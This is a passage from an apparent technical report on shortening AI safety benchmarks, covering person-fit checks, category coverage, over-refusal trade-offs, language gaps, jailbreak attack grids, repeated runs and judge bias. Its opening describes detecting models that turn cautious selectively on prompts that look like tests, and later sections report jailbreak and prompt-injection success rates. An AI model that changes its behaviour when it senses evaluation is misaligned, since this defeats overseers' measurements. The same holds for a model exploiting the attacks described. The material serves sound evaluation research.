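| Its weakest harm category | 28 of 31 | 90% |
| Prompts with a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Every prompt | 11 of 31 | 35% |

The method caught most models that became cautious on only some prompts (the targeted runs), because they passed prompts they would normally fail while still failing easier ones. A model that becomes cautious on every prompt (a uniform run) mostly looks like an ordinary model with higher ability. How often l_z flagged uniform runs depended heavily on the framing. It flagged two of 11 with the plain framing, two of 10 with the persona framing, and seven of 10 with the incentive framing. These are small numbers, and even for the targeted runs, the 95% Wilson interval for the share flagged is 75% to 97%.

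To catch uniform changes, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared a new ability estimate from 40 items with the model's earlier estimate. This comparison flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and both checks together caught 94–97% of runs in every condition. The comparison needs a trustworthy earlier estimate, which a new model doesn't have.

These results are weaker evidence about rare failures than the detection rates might suggest, because the models in the experiment became more cautious. An evaluator looking for rare failures wants to find a generally safe model that complies with a few dangerous requests. In principle l_z can detect that pattern, as the example with five failures shows, but this experiment didn't test it. The researchers also warn that models acting on a system prompt may be easier to detect than models that have learned through training to vary their behavior.

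A flag is a reason to test a model further, but it isn't proof of deception, because it may be a false alarm. If one model in 100 changes its behavior selectively, and the test catches 90% of such models with a 10% false-alarm rate, only about one flag in 12 is correct.

Person-fit would probably work poorly on very short forms. The shortest set Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried it on was a subsample of 100 prompts, with the plain framing only. Person-fit flagged all 11 targeted runs and one of 11 uniform runs, about the same as with the full 196 prompts. But 100 prompts is four times as long as their static tests, and a subsample of a benchmark still contains both easy and hard prompts.

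Choosing prompts for information weakens person-fit statistics more than using few prompts does. If an adaptive test matched difficulty to ability perfectly, the model would have a 50% chance of passing every prompt. Every pattern of responses would then be equally probable, so l_z couldn't flag any of them. Real adaptive tests don't match difficulty to ability that well, but the closer they come, the less person-fit statistics can detect. These statistics work best when the form includes prompts that the model should almost certainly pass, and selection by information leaves those prompts out.

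Even if an evaluator added easy prompts to a 25-prompt form so that the person-fit statistic l_z could work, the estimate of the model's ability would still be imprecise, and so would the predicted chance of each failure. With so few easy prompts, a reviewer can read every failure and judge how serious it is, which l_z doesn't measure.

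## Covering separate harms and separate traits

A short form can rank models almost exactly as the full battery does and still leave most kinds of harm untested. Models that refuse one kind of harmful request usually refuse the others too, so a few prompts from almost any category give a fair idea of the overall score. But those prompts can't show whether a model is weak in a category they leave out. Safety benchmarks also measure more than one trait. Models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones as well, and a single total can hide this trade-off.

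### Rankings that survive missing categories

AIR-Bench 2024 has 314 risk categories, but the adaptive test by Spagliardi and colleagues needed only six prompts to reach a rank correlation of 0.91. Six prompts can cover at most six categories, so at least 308 (98%) go untested for any one model. The categories tested may also differ between models.

Content coverage is the extent to which a test's items represent every part of what the test is supposed to measure. A high correlation is poor evidence of coverage. Suppose that in the 400-prompt example battery, models' true failure rates in any two of the eight categories have a correlation of 0.8 and vary equally widely. An evaluator who knew only each model's fraud rate, without any error, would have a score that correlates with the average of all eight categories at

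(1 + 7 × 0.8) / √(8 + 56 × 0.8) ≈ 0.91

That score would contain no information from a single weapons or self-harm prompt.

One badly misjudged model also has little effect on the correlation. If a short form ranks one of 50 models 20 places too high but otherwise orders them correctly, Spearman's correlation is still 0.98. The misplaced model could be one that refuses fraud requests but complies with weapons requests. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that safety might not be a single trait, since a model may resist direct harmful requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads.

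### How similar prompts raise reliability and lower validity

In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger described what she called the attenuation paradox. Making a test more reliable improves its validity only up to a point, and can reduce it beyond that. Clark and Watson (1995), in *Constructing Validity*, illustrate this with two questionnaires about negative mood, one with the items scared, angry, guilty, sad and scornful, and the other with scared, fearful, anxious, worried and nervous. Answers to the second set agree more closely, so it is more reliable, but it measures only anxiety.

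The same thing can happen with 40 prompts from the example battery. Suppose that, across models, passing one prompt correlates at 0.30 with passing another in the same category and at 0.24 with passing one in a different category. A form of 40 fraud prompts then has a reliability of 0.94, and a form with five prompts from each of the eight categories has a reliability of 0.93. An evaluator who chose by reliability would pick the fraud form, but its correlation with models' true average over all eight categories is only 0.88, compared with 0.97 for the mixed form.

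Reliability still matters because it limits validity. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* states that a score's correlation with any outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. Scores from a 40-prompt form with a reliability of 0.83 therefore cannot correlate above 0.91 with any outcome.

Psychologists disagreed about how often the paradox occurs in practice. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) describes an extreme case that Tucker worked out in 1946. If all items were equally difficult and perfectly correlated, anyone who passed one would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks. In *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, a reply to Loevinger, Lord (1954) agreed that the paradox exists but thought that people greatly exaggerated its extent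 in real aptitude and achievement tests. A test can lose much of its content long before its items correlate perfectly, as they do in Tucker's unlikely case.

Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions*, found such a loss in real answers. They used a search algorithm and 520 people's answers to 241 health questions to build 75-question tests, with 15 questions in each of five areas. When the algorithm selected questions whose answers agreed closely, 12 of the 15 questions about healthy behavior concerned nutrition, and none concerned drug use or personal hygiene. When it selected for varied content, those topics returned, but the area's reliability fell from 0.69 to 0.36. A search that balanced both aims reached 0.66 and covered a wider range of topics, although most questions were still about nutrition. Balancing them worked less well for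 questions about illness, where reliability fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

All three tests had the same number of questions in each area, so equal quotas did not prevent the narrowing. The five fraud prompts on a safety form could likewise all be requests for phishing emails, so an evaluator who sets quotas also has to read the chosen prompts.

Smith, McCarthy and Anderson, in *On the sins of short-form development*, want developers to show that a short form still covers each content domain of the original. Coverage can easily shrink, as it did in a questionnaire on drug-induced dissociation, a feeling of detachment from oneself or one's surroundings. According to *Development and validation of a short-form (6-item) version of the clinician-administered dissociative states scale*, the 19-item version had only two questions on amnesia, and the developers left one out of the six-item form because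 that question could not separate dissociative amnesia from the drug's ordinary effects on memory. The developers also point out that a short form inherits any gaps in the long one.

### How many traits safety benchmarks measure

High reliability doesn't show that a test measures a single trait. Clark and Watson cite an artificial 18-item test made of two sets of nine items. Items in the same set correlate at 0.50 and items in different sets are uncorrelated, yet the usual estimate of reliability is 0.85. To find out how many traits a test measures, researchers use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying traits, called factors, that could explain the correlations between scores.

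Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the abilities of 134 models on each of their eight benchmarks and applied factor analysis to the results. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three factors are the traits that their 25-item tests measure.

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
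| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

There is strong evidence for more than one factor, but weaker evidence for exactly three. Two factors scored 0.88 on a standard index of fit and three scored 0.97, where the usual minimum is 0.95. Another common check keeps a factor only if it is stronger than the matching factor in random data. One version of this check kept three factors and another kept two.

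Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted multidimensional models to the responses to individual prompts. Adding a second dimension improved the log-likelihood of responses from AI models left out of the fitting by 14,718, a third by another 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. Two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. The researchers are confident that there are at least two traits but say they can't clearly decide between two and three.

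The factor names are also uncertain. Of the eight benchmarks, only AdvBench and Health-ORSC score responses by searching for set phrases, so the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect that scoring method. Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, yet it belongs to the truthfulness factor. The researchers describe the names as summaries of patterns in the data, not as validated traits.

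Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, found something closer to a single trait. They analyzed responses to MultiJail, which has 315 requests, each in ten languages, covering 18 harm categories. The strongest factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next, and the researchers treat a ratio above 3 as evidence of one main trait. On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

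These results are compatible, because the number of factors depends on what the battery contains. MultiJail consists almost entirely of harmful requests, so it is unlikely to reveal a separate trait for truthfulness or for answering harmless questions. Together, the studies suggest that leaving out a harm category usually changes a ranking by refusal very little, but that harmful requests cannot replace tests of the other traits. Zhang and colleagues expect some models to have gaps in particular harm categories despite the strong common factor.

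### Harmful and harmless requests in one score

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, which is called over-refusal. Ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, where a model scores by refusing harmful requests, had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, where a model scores by answering harmless ones.

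This affects how well a short form can reproduce an average of the three benchmarks. With 25 adaptively chosen items, the short form's rank correlation with the plain average was 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that refusing a harmless request raised the average, increased the correlation to 0.96.

Reversing the score makes the average easier to reproduce because the real differences between models no longer cancel out. If the three scores each have a variance of 1 and their average correlation is r, the variance of their sum is 3 + 6r. The average correlation was −0.18 before the reversal and 0.78 after it, which gives variances of 1.9 and 7.7. The chance error from using only 25 items doesn't depend on the direction of scoring, so its variance relative to that of the real differences is about four times as large before the reversal.

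Reversing OR-Bench-Hard produced a similar gain in the average of all eight benchmarks. With 25 random items, it raised the correlation from 0.65 to 0.82, a bigger improvement than any item-selection method achieved over random sampling.

However, the reversed average measures how strict a model is, so a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. The table shows four invented models, each with the same refusal rate on both harmful-request benchmarks.

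| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Plain average | Reversed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 100% | 100 | 67 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 | 100 |
| Strict | 95% | 40% | 77 | 83 |
| Lenient | 60% | 90% | 70 | 43 |

The reversed average ranks the model that refuses everything above the ideal one. The plain average ranks those two correctly, but it gives the strict and lenient models similar scores although they behave very differently. The improvement from 0.79 to 0.96 shows that strictness is easier to measure with a few prompts, not that the reversed average is a better measure of safety.

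Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates a model's willingness to refuse from its skill at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, calculate the skill as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The strict model in the table has a d′ of 1.4 and the lenient one 1.5, so they distinguish the two kinds of request about equally well. The 40-point gap in their reversed averages comes from willingness to refuse.

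Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models system prompts with different priorities. All 13 became more willing to refuse when the system prompt stressed refusing unsafe requests than when it stressed answering directly. Effects on d′ were smaller and varied between models. A developer could therefore raise a model's reversed average by changing one instruction, without making the model any better at recognizing harm. (The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the results for them individually are imprecise.)

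An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting the share of harmful requests refused separately from the share of harmless requests answered. A short form then needs enough prompts of both kinds, even if the full battery combines the results into one score.

### Mixed prompts within a single benchmark

Evaluators can't rely on a benchmark's name to know which trait its prompts measure. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI research institute Ai2, analyzes 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Ten of the benchmarks came from a safety suite and six tested general reasoning. The researchers used multidimensional item response theory, which gives each model several abilities and estimates how strongly each question depends on each ability. Although they didn't specify which benchmarks belonged together, the analysis produced two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning.

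WildJailbreak, for example, has 2,250 prompts, of which 250 are harmless. Scores on its harmful prompts correlated with the safety dimension, while scores on the harmless ones correlated more with general reasoning. XSTest, which is split evenly between tests of over-refusal and tests of safety, correlated about equally with both dimensions. Scores on most of HarmBench correlated with safety, but scores on its requests for copyrighted text did not. BBQ, a social bias test that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety.

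Selecting prompts by how informative they are about the main safety dimension would probably drop most of WildJailbreak's 250 harmless prompts. Those are the only prompts in the benchmark that could reveal over-refusal, so the short form might rank models more accurately on safety but be less able to detect over-refusal. A random tenth of the benchmark would contain about 25 harmless prompts.

Ai2 found that a well-chosen 10% of questions generally ranked models in nearly the same order on the underlying abilities. But the researchers tested this on the same benchmarks they had used to build the method, and all 100 models dated from March 2025 or earlier. They also warned that another mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions of ability.

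### Weaknesses in particular languages

A short form given only in English can miss a model's weakness in another language, and it can also make a model look worse than it is in other languages. Zhang and colleagues collected 1.9 million responses from 16 base models run with different sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which fit the researchers' expectation, based on earlier studies, that models would fail most in languages with little training data. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most in English, including all 16 Grok configurations, which failed 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstood requests explained very little of Grok's pattern.

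To separate the possible causes, the researchers extended the two-parameter IRT model:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)]))

Ability (θ), difficulty (b) and discrimination (a) are as before, with difficulty measured in English. The new terms are δ, an adjustment to a model's safety in one language; γ, the general difficulty of that language; and τ, the extra difficulty of one prompt in that language. A high τ means that a translated prompt gets more unsafe responses than expected given the model, the language and the English version.

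The highest values of τ were most common among prompts about theft, property crime and weapons. Some came from bad translations, such as one that turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it. Native speakers rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and judged 40 of them poor or unintelligible. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so correcting the translations would leave most of the differences in place.

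To put all the results on one scale, the researchers picked 40 prompts that work alike in every language. A short form made of those prompts would allow fair comparisons of a model's general safety across languages. It would be poor at finding weaknesses specific to one language, because the researchers chose the prompts that show the fewest such weaknesses.

Testing in several languages also multiplies the number of categories to cover. Eight harm categories in ten languages make 80 combinations, so 40 prompts can cover at most half of them. Running all 40 prompts in every language would produce 400 responses and cost about $16, at the earlier estimate of four cents each. Since the requests are the same in each language, differences between languages can't come from one language getting harder requests by chance. Checking the translations would probably cost more than running them.

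### The price of a score for each category

The simplest way to keep coverage is to set a quota for each category, as psychologists routinely do. *Psychometric properties of MyCommunication-Children* describes an item bank about how children take part in conversation. Questions for its general short form were chosen for high discrimination, but at least one had to come from each of five domains. *Assessment of the quality of measures of child oral health-related quality of life* describes short forms with exactly two or four questions per domain.

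A quota ensures that every category is included, but a category may still have too few prompts to give a usable score. The 40-prompt form has five prompts in each category, so a category's measured failure rate can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. If a model fails one of five, the 95% Wilson interval for its true rate runs from 4% to 62%.

Category scores based on only a few prompts also produce false alarms. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 10% in each of eight categories, and each category is tested with five prompts. There is a 49% chance that the model fails at least two prompts in some category. Its measured failure rate there would be 40% or more, which would wrongly suggest that the model is weaker in that category than in others.

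| Prompts per category | Total prompts | Standard error of a category's rate, if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 13 points |
| 25 | 200 | 6 points |
| 36 | 288 | 5 points |
| 50 | 400 | 4 points |

Reducing the error to five points in every category takes 288 prompts, nearly three quarters of the battery, which leaves little reason to shorten it. If only the weapons category needs a separate score, the evaluator can keep all 50 weapons prompts and five from each of the other categories, 85 in total. To estimate the overall failure rate, the evaluator must then count each response outside the weapons category ten times as much as a weapons response, because five prompts represent 50.

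Using one short form per trait costs less than using one per category, because there are fewer traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 75 items for their three traits. A separate form for truthfulness ranked models on TruthfulQA with a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.60 when the same number of items came from a single form for all eight benchmarks. In the example battery, every prompt is a harmful request, so a test of over-refusal would require new prompts. Adding 40 harmless requests would double the cost of the short form from about $1.60 to $3.20 and let it measure both kinds of behavior with similar precision, but it would still not produce a score for fraud or weapons.

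Multidimensional IRT can estimate an ability for every category from only 40 responses, because it uses results in one category to improve the estimates for the others. However, it needs much more data from earlier models. If each of the 400 prompts could depend on all eight abilities, the software would need to estimate about 3,600 values, compared with 800 for the ordinary two-parameter model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had up to 25,000 values to estimate from 134 models in their largest multidimensional fit, and they preferred a simpler analysis for their main results. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) caution in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that data from AI benchmarks often differ from the human test data for which researchers developed the standard methods.

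Even with enough data, a category's estimate may depend little on results from that category. Suppose again that failure rates in different categories have a correlation of 0.8, and that each category's rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across models. If the evaluator knew a model's exact rates in seven categories, the typical error in predicting the eighth would be 4.8 points. Using only five prompts from the eighth category would give an error of about 13 points for a model that fails 10% of the time, so the method would rely mostly on the prediction from the other seven. That is sensible for a typical model, but if a model is safe everywhere except on weapons requests, the method would pull its estimated weapons failure rate toward its low rates elsewhere and hide much of the weakness.

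Quotas are the best default for the 40-prompt form because they need no past results. When two traits conflict, such as refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, separate forms are worth the extra prompts. Multidimensional IRT is more useful for finding out what a large battery measures than for scoring categories from a few responses.

### When to call a category untested

An evaluator should report a category as untested if the model answered no prompts from it, even if the short form predicts the total score well. The same applies if the only prompts were mistranslated or the judge returned no valid verdict on them. One list of untested categories is enough for a static form, but an adaptive test needs a separate list for each model. A category is still untested if a statistical model has only predicted its score from other categories.

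If a category has only a few prompts, the evaluator can report the count, such as "no failures in five prompts," instead of a percentage or a grade. The number of prompts needed to justify a score depends on the decision it will inform. For example, the evaluator needs 29 random weapons prompts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model fails fewer than 10% of weapons requests.

The name of a shortened test's score should match what the test still covers. Steger and colleagues advise psychologists to reconsider a test's label when they can't keep its full content. Forty harmful requests in English, answered once each, support a score for "refusal of harmful requests in English" but not one for "safety." The list of untested harms should also include those the full battery never covered.

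## Cutting attacks, repeated runs and judging

With 200 runs, an evaluator can compare models with a standard error of about 5 or about 14 percentage points, depending on how they divide the runs between requests and attacks. The calculations so far assumed that each prompt in a battery is answered once and judged once. In a jailbreak battery, each request is combined with several attacks, each combination may run several times, and one or more judges score every response. An evaluator can cut the number of requests, attacks, repeated runs or judges, but some cuts cause problems other than lost precision. Cutting repeated runs can change what the score measures, and relying on a single judge adds an error that more prompts can't reduce.

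### Dividing runs between requests and attacks

Classical test theory, the source of the Spearman–Brown formula, puts all measurement error into a single term. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the error by source. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) lists raters, test items and testing occasions as typical sources. Once test designers know how much error each source contributes, they can work out which cuts will add the least error.

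In a jailbreak battery the test-takers are models, and the sources of error include requests, attacks and repeated runs. If every model gets the same grid, a request that is hard for all of them doesn't disturb the comparison. The error comes from requests and attacks that are harder for one model than for the others. The error variance of a model's score, relative to the other models, is

V(model×request)/n_r + V(model×attack)/n_a + V(residual)/(n_r n_a n_k)

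where n_r is the number of requests, n_a the number of attacks and n_k the number of runs of each combination. V(model×request) measures how much the differences between models change from one request to another, and V(model×attack) does the same for attacks. The residual contains everything else, including chance differences between runs.

Suppose the three variances are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.14, with a failure scored as 1 and a pass as 0. Running 200 requests under 10 attacks, once each, gives an error variance of 0.0002 + 0.002 + 0.00007 = 0.00227, and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.048. Almost 90% of the error variance comes from having only ten attacks. The table compares this grid with three ways of cutting it to a tenth of its size. The reliabilities assume that models' true failure rates have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

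| Design | Runs | Standard error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 requests × 10 attacks | 2,000 | 0.048 | 0.90 |
| 20 requests × 10 attacks | 200 | 0.069 | 0.81 |
| 200 requests × 1 attack | 200 | 0.145 | 0.48 |
| 200 requests, each under one of 10 attacks in rotation | 200 | 0.054 | 0.87 |

Keeping all the requests but only one attack is by far the worst cut, because the full attack variance of 0.02 remains. Even an unlimited number of requests would leave a standard error of 0.141. Standard errors for the difference between two models are 1.4 times those in the table, so the single-attack design couldn't reliably separate models 20 points apart.

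The rotated design does almost as well as the full grid. It pairs the first request with the first attack, the second request with the second attack, and so on, returning to the first attack after the tenth. Each attack still appears 20 times, and the test covers 200 different requests. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same rotation for judges. The rotation works for attacks as long as every model gets the same pairs of request and attack.

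These figures treat the ten attacks as a sample of the many that people might use. If an evaluator cares only about those ten, the attack term disappears from any design that includes them all. The standard error is then 0.016 for the full grid and 0.030 for the rotated design, but still about 0.14 for the single-attack design.

Repeating runs adds little precision here. Running each combination in the 20 × 10 grid five times takes 1,000 runs and lowers the standard error from 0.069 to 0.064. Using the same 1,000 runs to test 100 requests once under each of the ten attacks lowers it to 0.050. Even 0.064 is optimistic because, as Anand (2026) points out in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, part of the residual is not run-to-run noise. One model may be consistently weak against a particular request under a particular attack, and running that combination again only confirms the weakness. With one run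 per combination, it is impossible to separate this part of the residual from run-to-run noise.

An evaluator can estimate the variances from a full grid that several earlier models have completed. The error terms are easier to estimate than the spread between models. In Anand's data on 42 systems, the uncertainty was about 7% either way for the smallest detectable difference, but more than 100% for the variance between systems. This is a good reason to plan a short form around its standard error rather than its reliability.

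### Average attacks and the best attack

An average over attacks may be the wrong measure, because attackers don't choose attacks at random. Suppose Model E fails 10% of requests under each of ten attacks, while Model F fails 1% under nine of them and 91% under the tenth. Both average 10%, but anyone who knows about the tenth attack can make Model F fail on 91% of requests. A short form that keeps one attack at random will miss this weakness nine times in ten.

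Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how much the possible measures of attack success can differ. They ran nine configurations of one attack on 100 HarmBench requests against Mistral-7B, a small open model. The average success rate was 39.7% and the best configuration reached 69%, but 88% of the requests succeeded under at least one configuration. For another attack, with 36 configurations, the three figures were 15.9%, 81% and 100%.

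A randomly chosen configuration gives an unbiased estimate of the average rate but tends to understate the highest rate. Even the configuration with the highest rate misses requests that only the others can unlock. To measure combined exposure, the share of requests that at least one attack unlocks, an evaluator has to try every attack on the same requests. The 20 × 10 grid allows this. The rotated design is better for comparing averages, but it can't measure combined exposure because it doesn't try every attack on the same requests.

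Estimating the best attack's success rate from a short form creates the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose that ten attacks all have a true success rate of 20%. If the evaluator tries each on 20 requests and the results are independent, the highest observed rate will average about 34%, because the evaluator is picking the luckiest result. With 200 requests per attack, it would average about 24%. One remedy is to screen all the attacks on a few requests, then run the two or three strongest on fresh requests and report only the second set.

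### Keeping the prompts that worked before

In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) select individual combinations of request and attack instead of dropping whole requests or attacks. They started with 200 HarmBench requests and ran eight existing attacks, four using a single message and four using a conversation, against four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which they call development models. They then picked sets of 500 prompts from the large pool this produced.

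The simplest rule keeps the prompts that succeeded on the most development models. A second rule goes through the requests in turn and takes the most successful remaining prompt for each. A combined rule takes the best prompt for each request and fills the remaining places with the most successful prompts overall. The table gives results for the single-message attacks on ten models that were not used in the selection. Two models count as separated if the 95% confidence intervals of their attack success rates don't overlap.

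| Selection rule | Average attack success rate | Model pairs separated, of 45 | Requests included, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 39 | 190 |
| Most development models | 81.8% | 32 | 155 |
| Best prompt for each request | 73.3% | 38 | 200 |
| Combined | 80.3% | 34 | 200 |

The selection carried over to new models. By comparison, the plain HarmBench requests succeeded 18.4% of the time. The results also depended little on which model families were in the development set. Removing the Llama or Gemma models and selecting again changed the success rates of related models by less than two percentage points. A new set that shared no prompts with the original ranked 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order.

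But a rule that keeps successful prompts favors weaknesses that many models share. It tends to drop an attack that works on only one development model, and it can't select for prompts that would work only on a future model. It also favors requests that models can easily be made to answer, which is why the first rule dropped 45 of the 200 requests. The missing requests may include those that developers have guarded against most carefully, where a new failure would matter most.

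Keeping the most successful prompts can also make models harder to tell apart. The first rule separated seven fewer pairs of models than random selection did, but with the conversational attacks it separated 32 pairs and random selection separated 31.

A set like this suits a developer who wants to check quickly whether known attacks still work. Its success rate is high because the researchers selected attacks for their success, so a result of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of all attacks work on the model.

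### One run or a hundred

If a model has a chance p of failing a request on each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of failing at least once in K runs is

1 − (1 − p)^K

Many studies count an attack as successful if any of its attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one run, about 10% with ten and 63% with 100. An evaluator who cuts such a test from 100 runs per request to one therefore estimates the 1% instead of the 63%, and adding more requests won't close that gap.

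Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. They found the problem in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method was counted as succeeding on a request if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second had only one response per request. A method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses about 98% of the time.

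The average failure rate on single runs isn't enough to predict how many requests a model will fail at least once over many runs. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of failing each request each time it is run, and another always fails one request in 100 and never fails the rest. Both have an average failure rate of 1% on single runs. After 100 runs of each request, the first model will have failed about 63% of the requests at least once, and the second still 1%.

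Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect in two Llama 2 models. They varied settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. The success rate of single responses stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success.

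Applying the formula to an average can therefore overstate the risk. VentureBeat cites prompt injection tests in a graphical interface from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have reached 98% after 20 attempts. The measured rate was lower, probably because some cases resist nearly every attempt.

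Models can fail when run many times, even without an attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model in their original wording. With one response per request, a language-model judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests, while an informal check by hand gave about 42%.

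In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) asked how many runs it takes to reach a reliable verdict. He tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, with five runs at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts on different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the verdict from many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at the highest temperature. Larsen recommends one run at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

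That advice suits an evaluator who wants each prompt's usual verdict, but not one looking for rare failures, because a prompt that fails on two runs in 20 still has a usual verdict of safe. If a request fails 10% of the time, there is only a 27% chance that three runs will include a failure.

How to divide runs among requests therefore depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. To estimate an average failure rate, the best use of the budget is usually to run many different requests once each. To measure the effect of persistence, the evaluator can run a few serious requests many times each. Running ten requests 100 times each costs about $40 at the earlier estimate of four cents per response. It takes 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a single request fails less than 1% of the time. The report should always give K with the result.

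### Judge errors that remain in a longer test

Suppose that a model's true failure rate is α. If the judge makes the same kinds of error on all its responses, the expected measured rate is

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet its estimates of their failure rates average 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply that it flags 76% of the first system's real failures and 16% of its safe responses, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. The estimates are biased despite the judge's equal accuracy on both systems because it makes a different mix of mistakes on each.

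This can happen with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often misread a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. If a judge's error rates are the same for every model, the expected ranking is still correct, but the differences between models shrink. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 reduces a true difference of 10 points to 6.

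A longer test can't remove the bias, because the measured rate approaches the value given by the formula rather than α. In the example, the false difference is 14 points. With 40 separate prompts per system, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so a careful evaluator would draw no conclusion. With 400 prompts per system, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the evaluator would confidently report that one of two equally safe systems is safer.

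False positives matter most for the safest models. If a model fails 1% of requests, and the judge flags 90% of failures and 2% of safe responses, the measured failure rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flags are false. Repeated runs make this worse when a single flag counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false positive rate of 1% could count 39.5% of goals as successes after 50 attempts each, even if no attempt worked. After 100 attempts the figure would be 63%, the same as for a model that actually fails 1% of the time.

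Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three models and scored the results in several ways. One attack ranked first, with a 96.0% success rate, when any response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model judged the responses. Many of the responses avoided the refusal phrases without answering the request.

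Adding a second judge can improve reliability more than adding prompts. In generalizability theory, a judge who is harsher on some models than on others adds a term V(model×judge)/n_j to the error variance, where n_j is the number of judges. Adding prompts doesn't reduce this term. Anand measured it on MT-Bench, a benchmark of general conversation, using a panel of nine language-model judges that scored responses from 0 to 5. With one judge, reliability could not exceed 0.60 however many questions the test had. With only the six current models as judges, the limit was 0.80. Judges may disagree less about safety verdicts than about quality ratings, so these limits may not carry over to a jailbreak battery.

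Using several judges doesn't have to take more judge calls. Zhu and colleagues rotate five judges over the responses, so that each judge scores a fifth of them. In their test on MT-Bench, the five judges were also the models being evaluated. With the same number of calls, a single judge put the wrong model first 51% of the time, compared with 20% for the rotation, measured against the whole panel's average verdict. Rotation doesn't remove errors that all five judges share. Better instructions can also reduce the number of judges needed. With MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, scale and reference answers, Anand needed three judges to reach a reliability of 0.80, compared with 18 under generic instructions.

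One misjudged response moves the score by four percentage points on a 25-item form and by a quarter of a point on the 400-prompt battery. But the longer test will also contain more misjudged responses, so the average bias is the same. The short form is easier to check, because one person can read all 25 responses in under an hour. An evaluator who has cut the prompts can use some of the resources saved to improve the judging.

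### When the same model gets a different score

Hosted models can change their answers even when the evaluator changes nothing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues repeatedly queried the same hosted models through the same endpoints and compared the verdicts on the responses. The classifier that scores Do-Not-Answer gave different verdicts on a median of 2.8% of items between two collections, compared with 25% for the TruthfulQA judge. That judge scores how closely a response resembles reference answers, so a small change in wording can push a response across its threshold.

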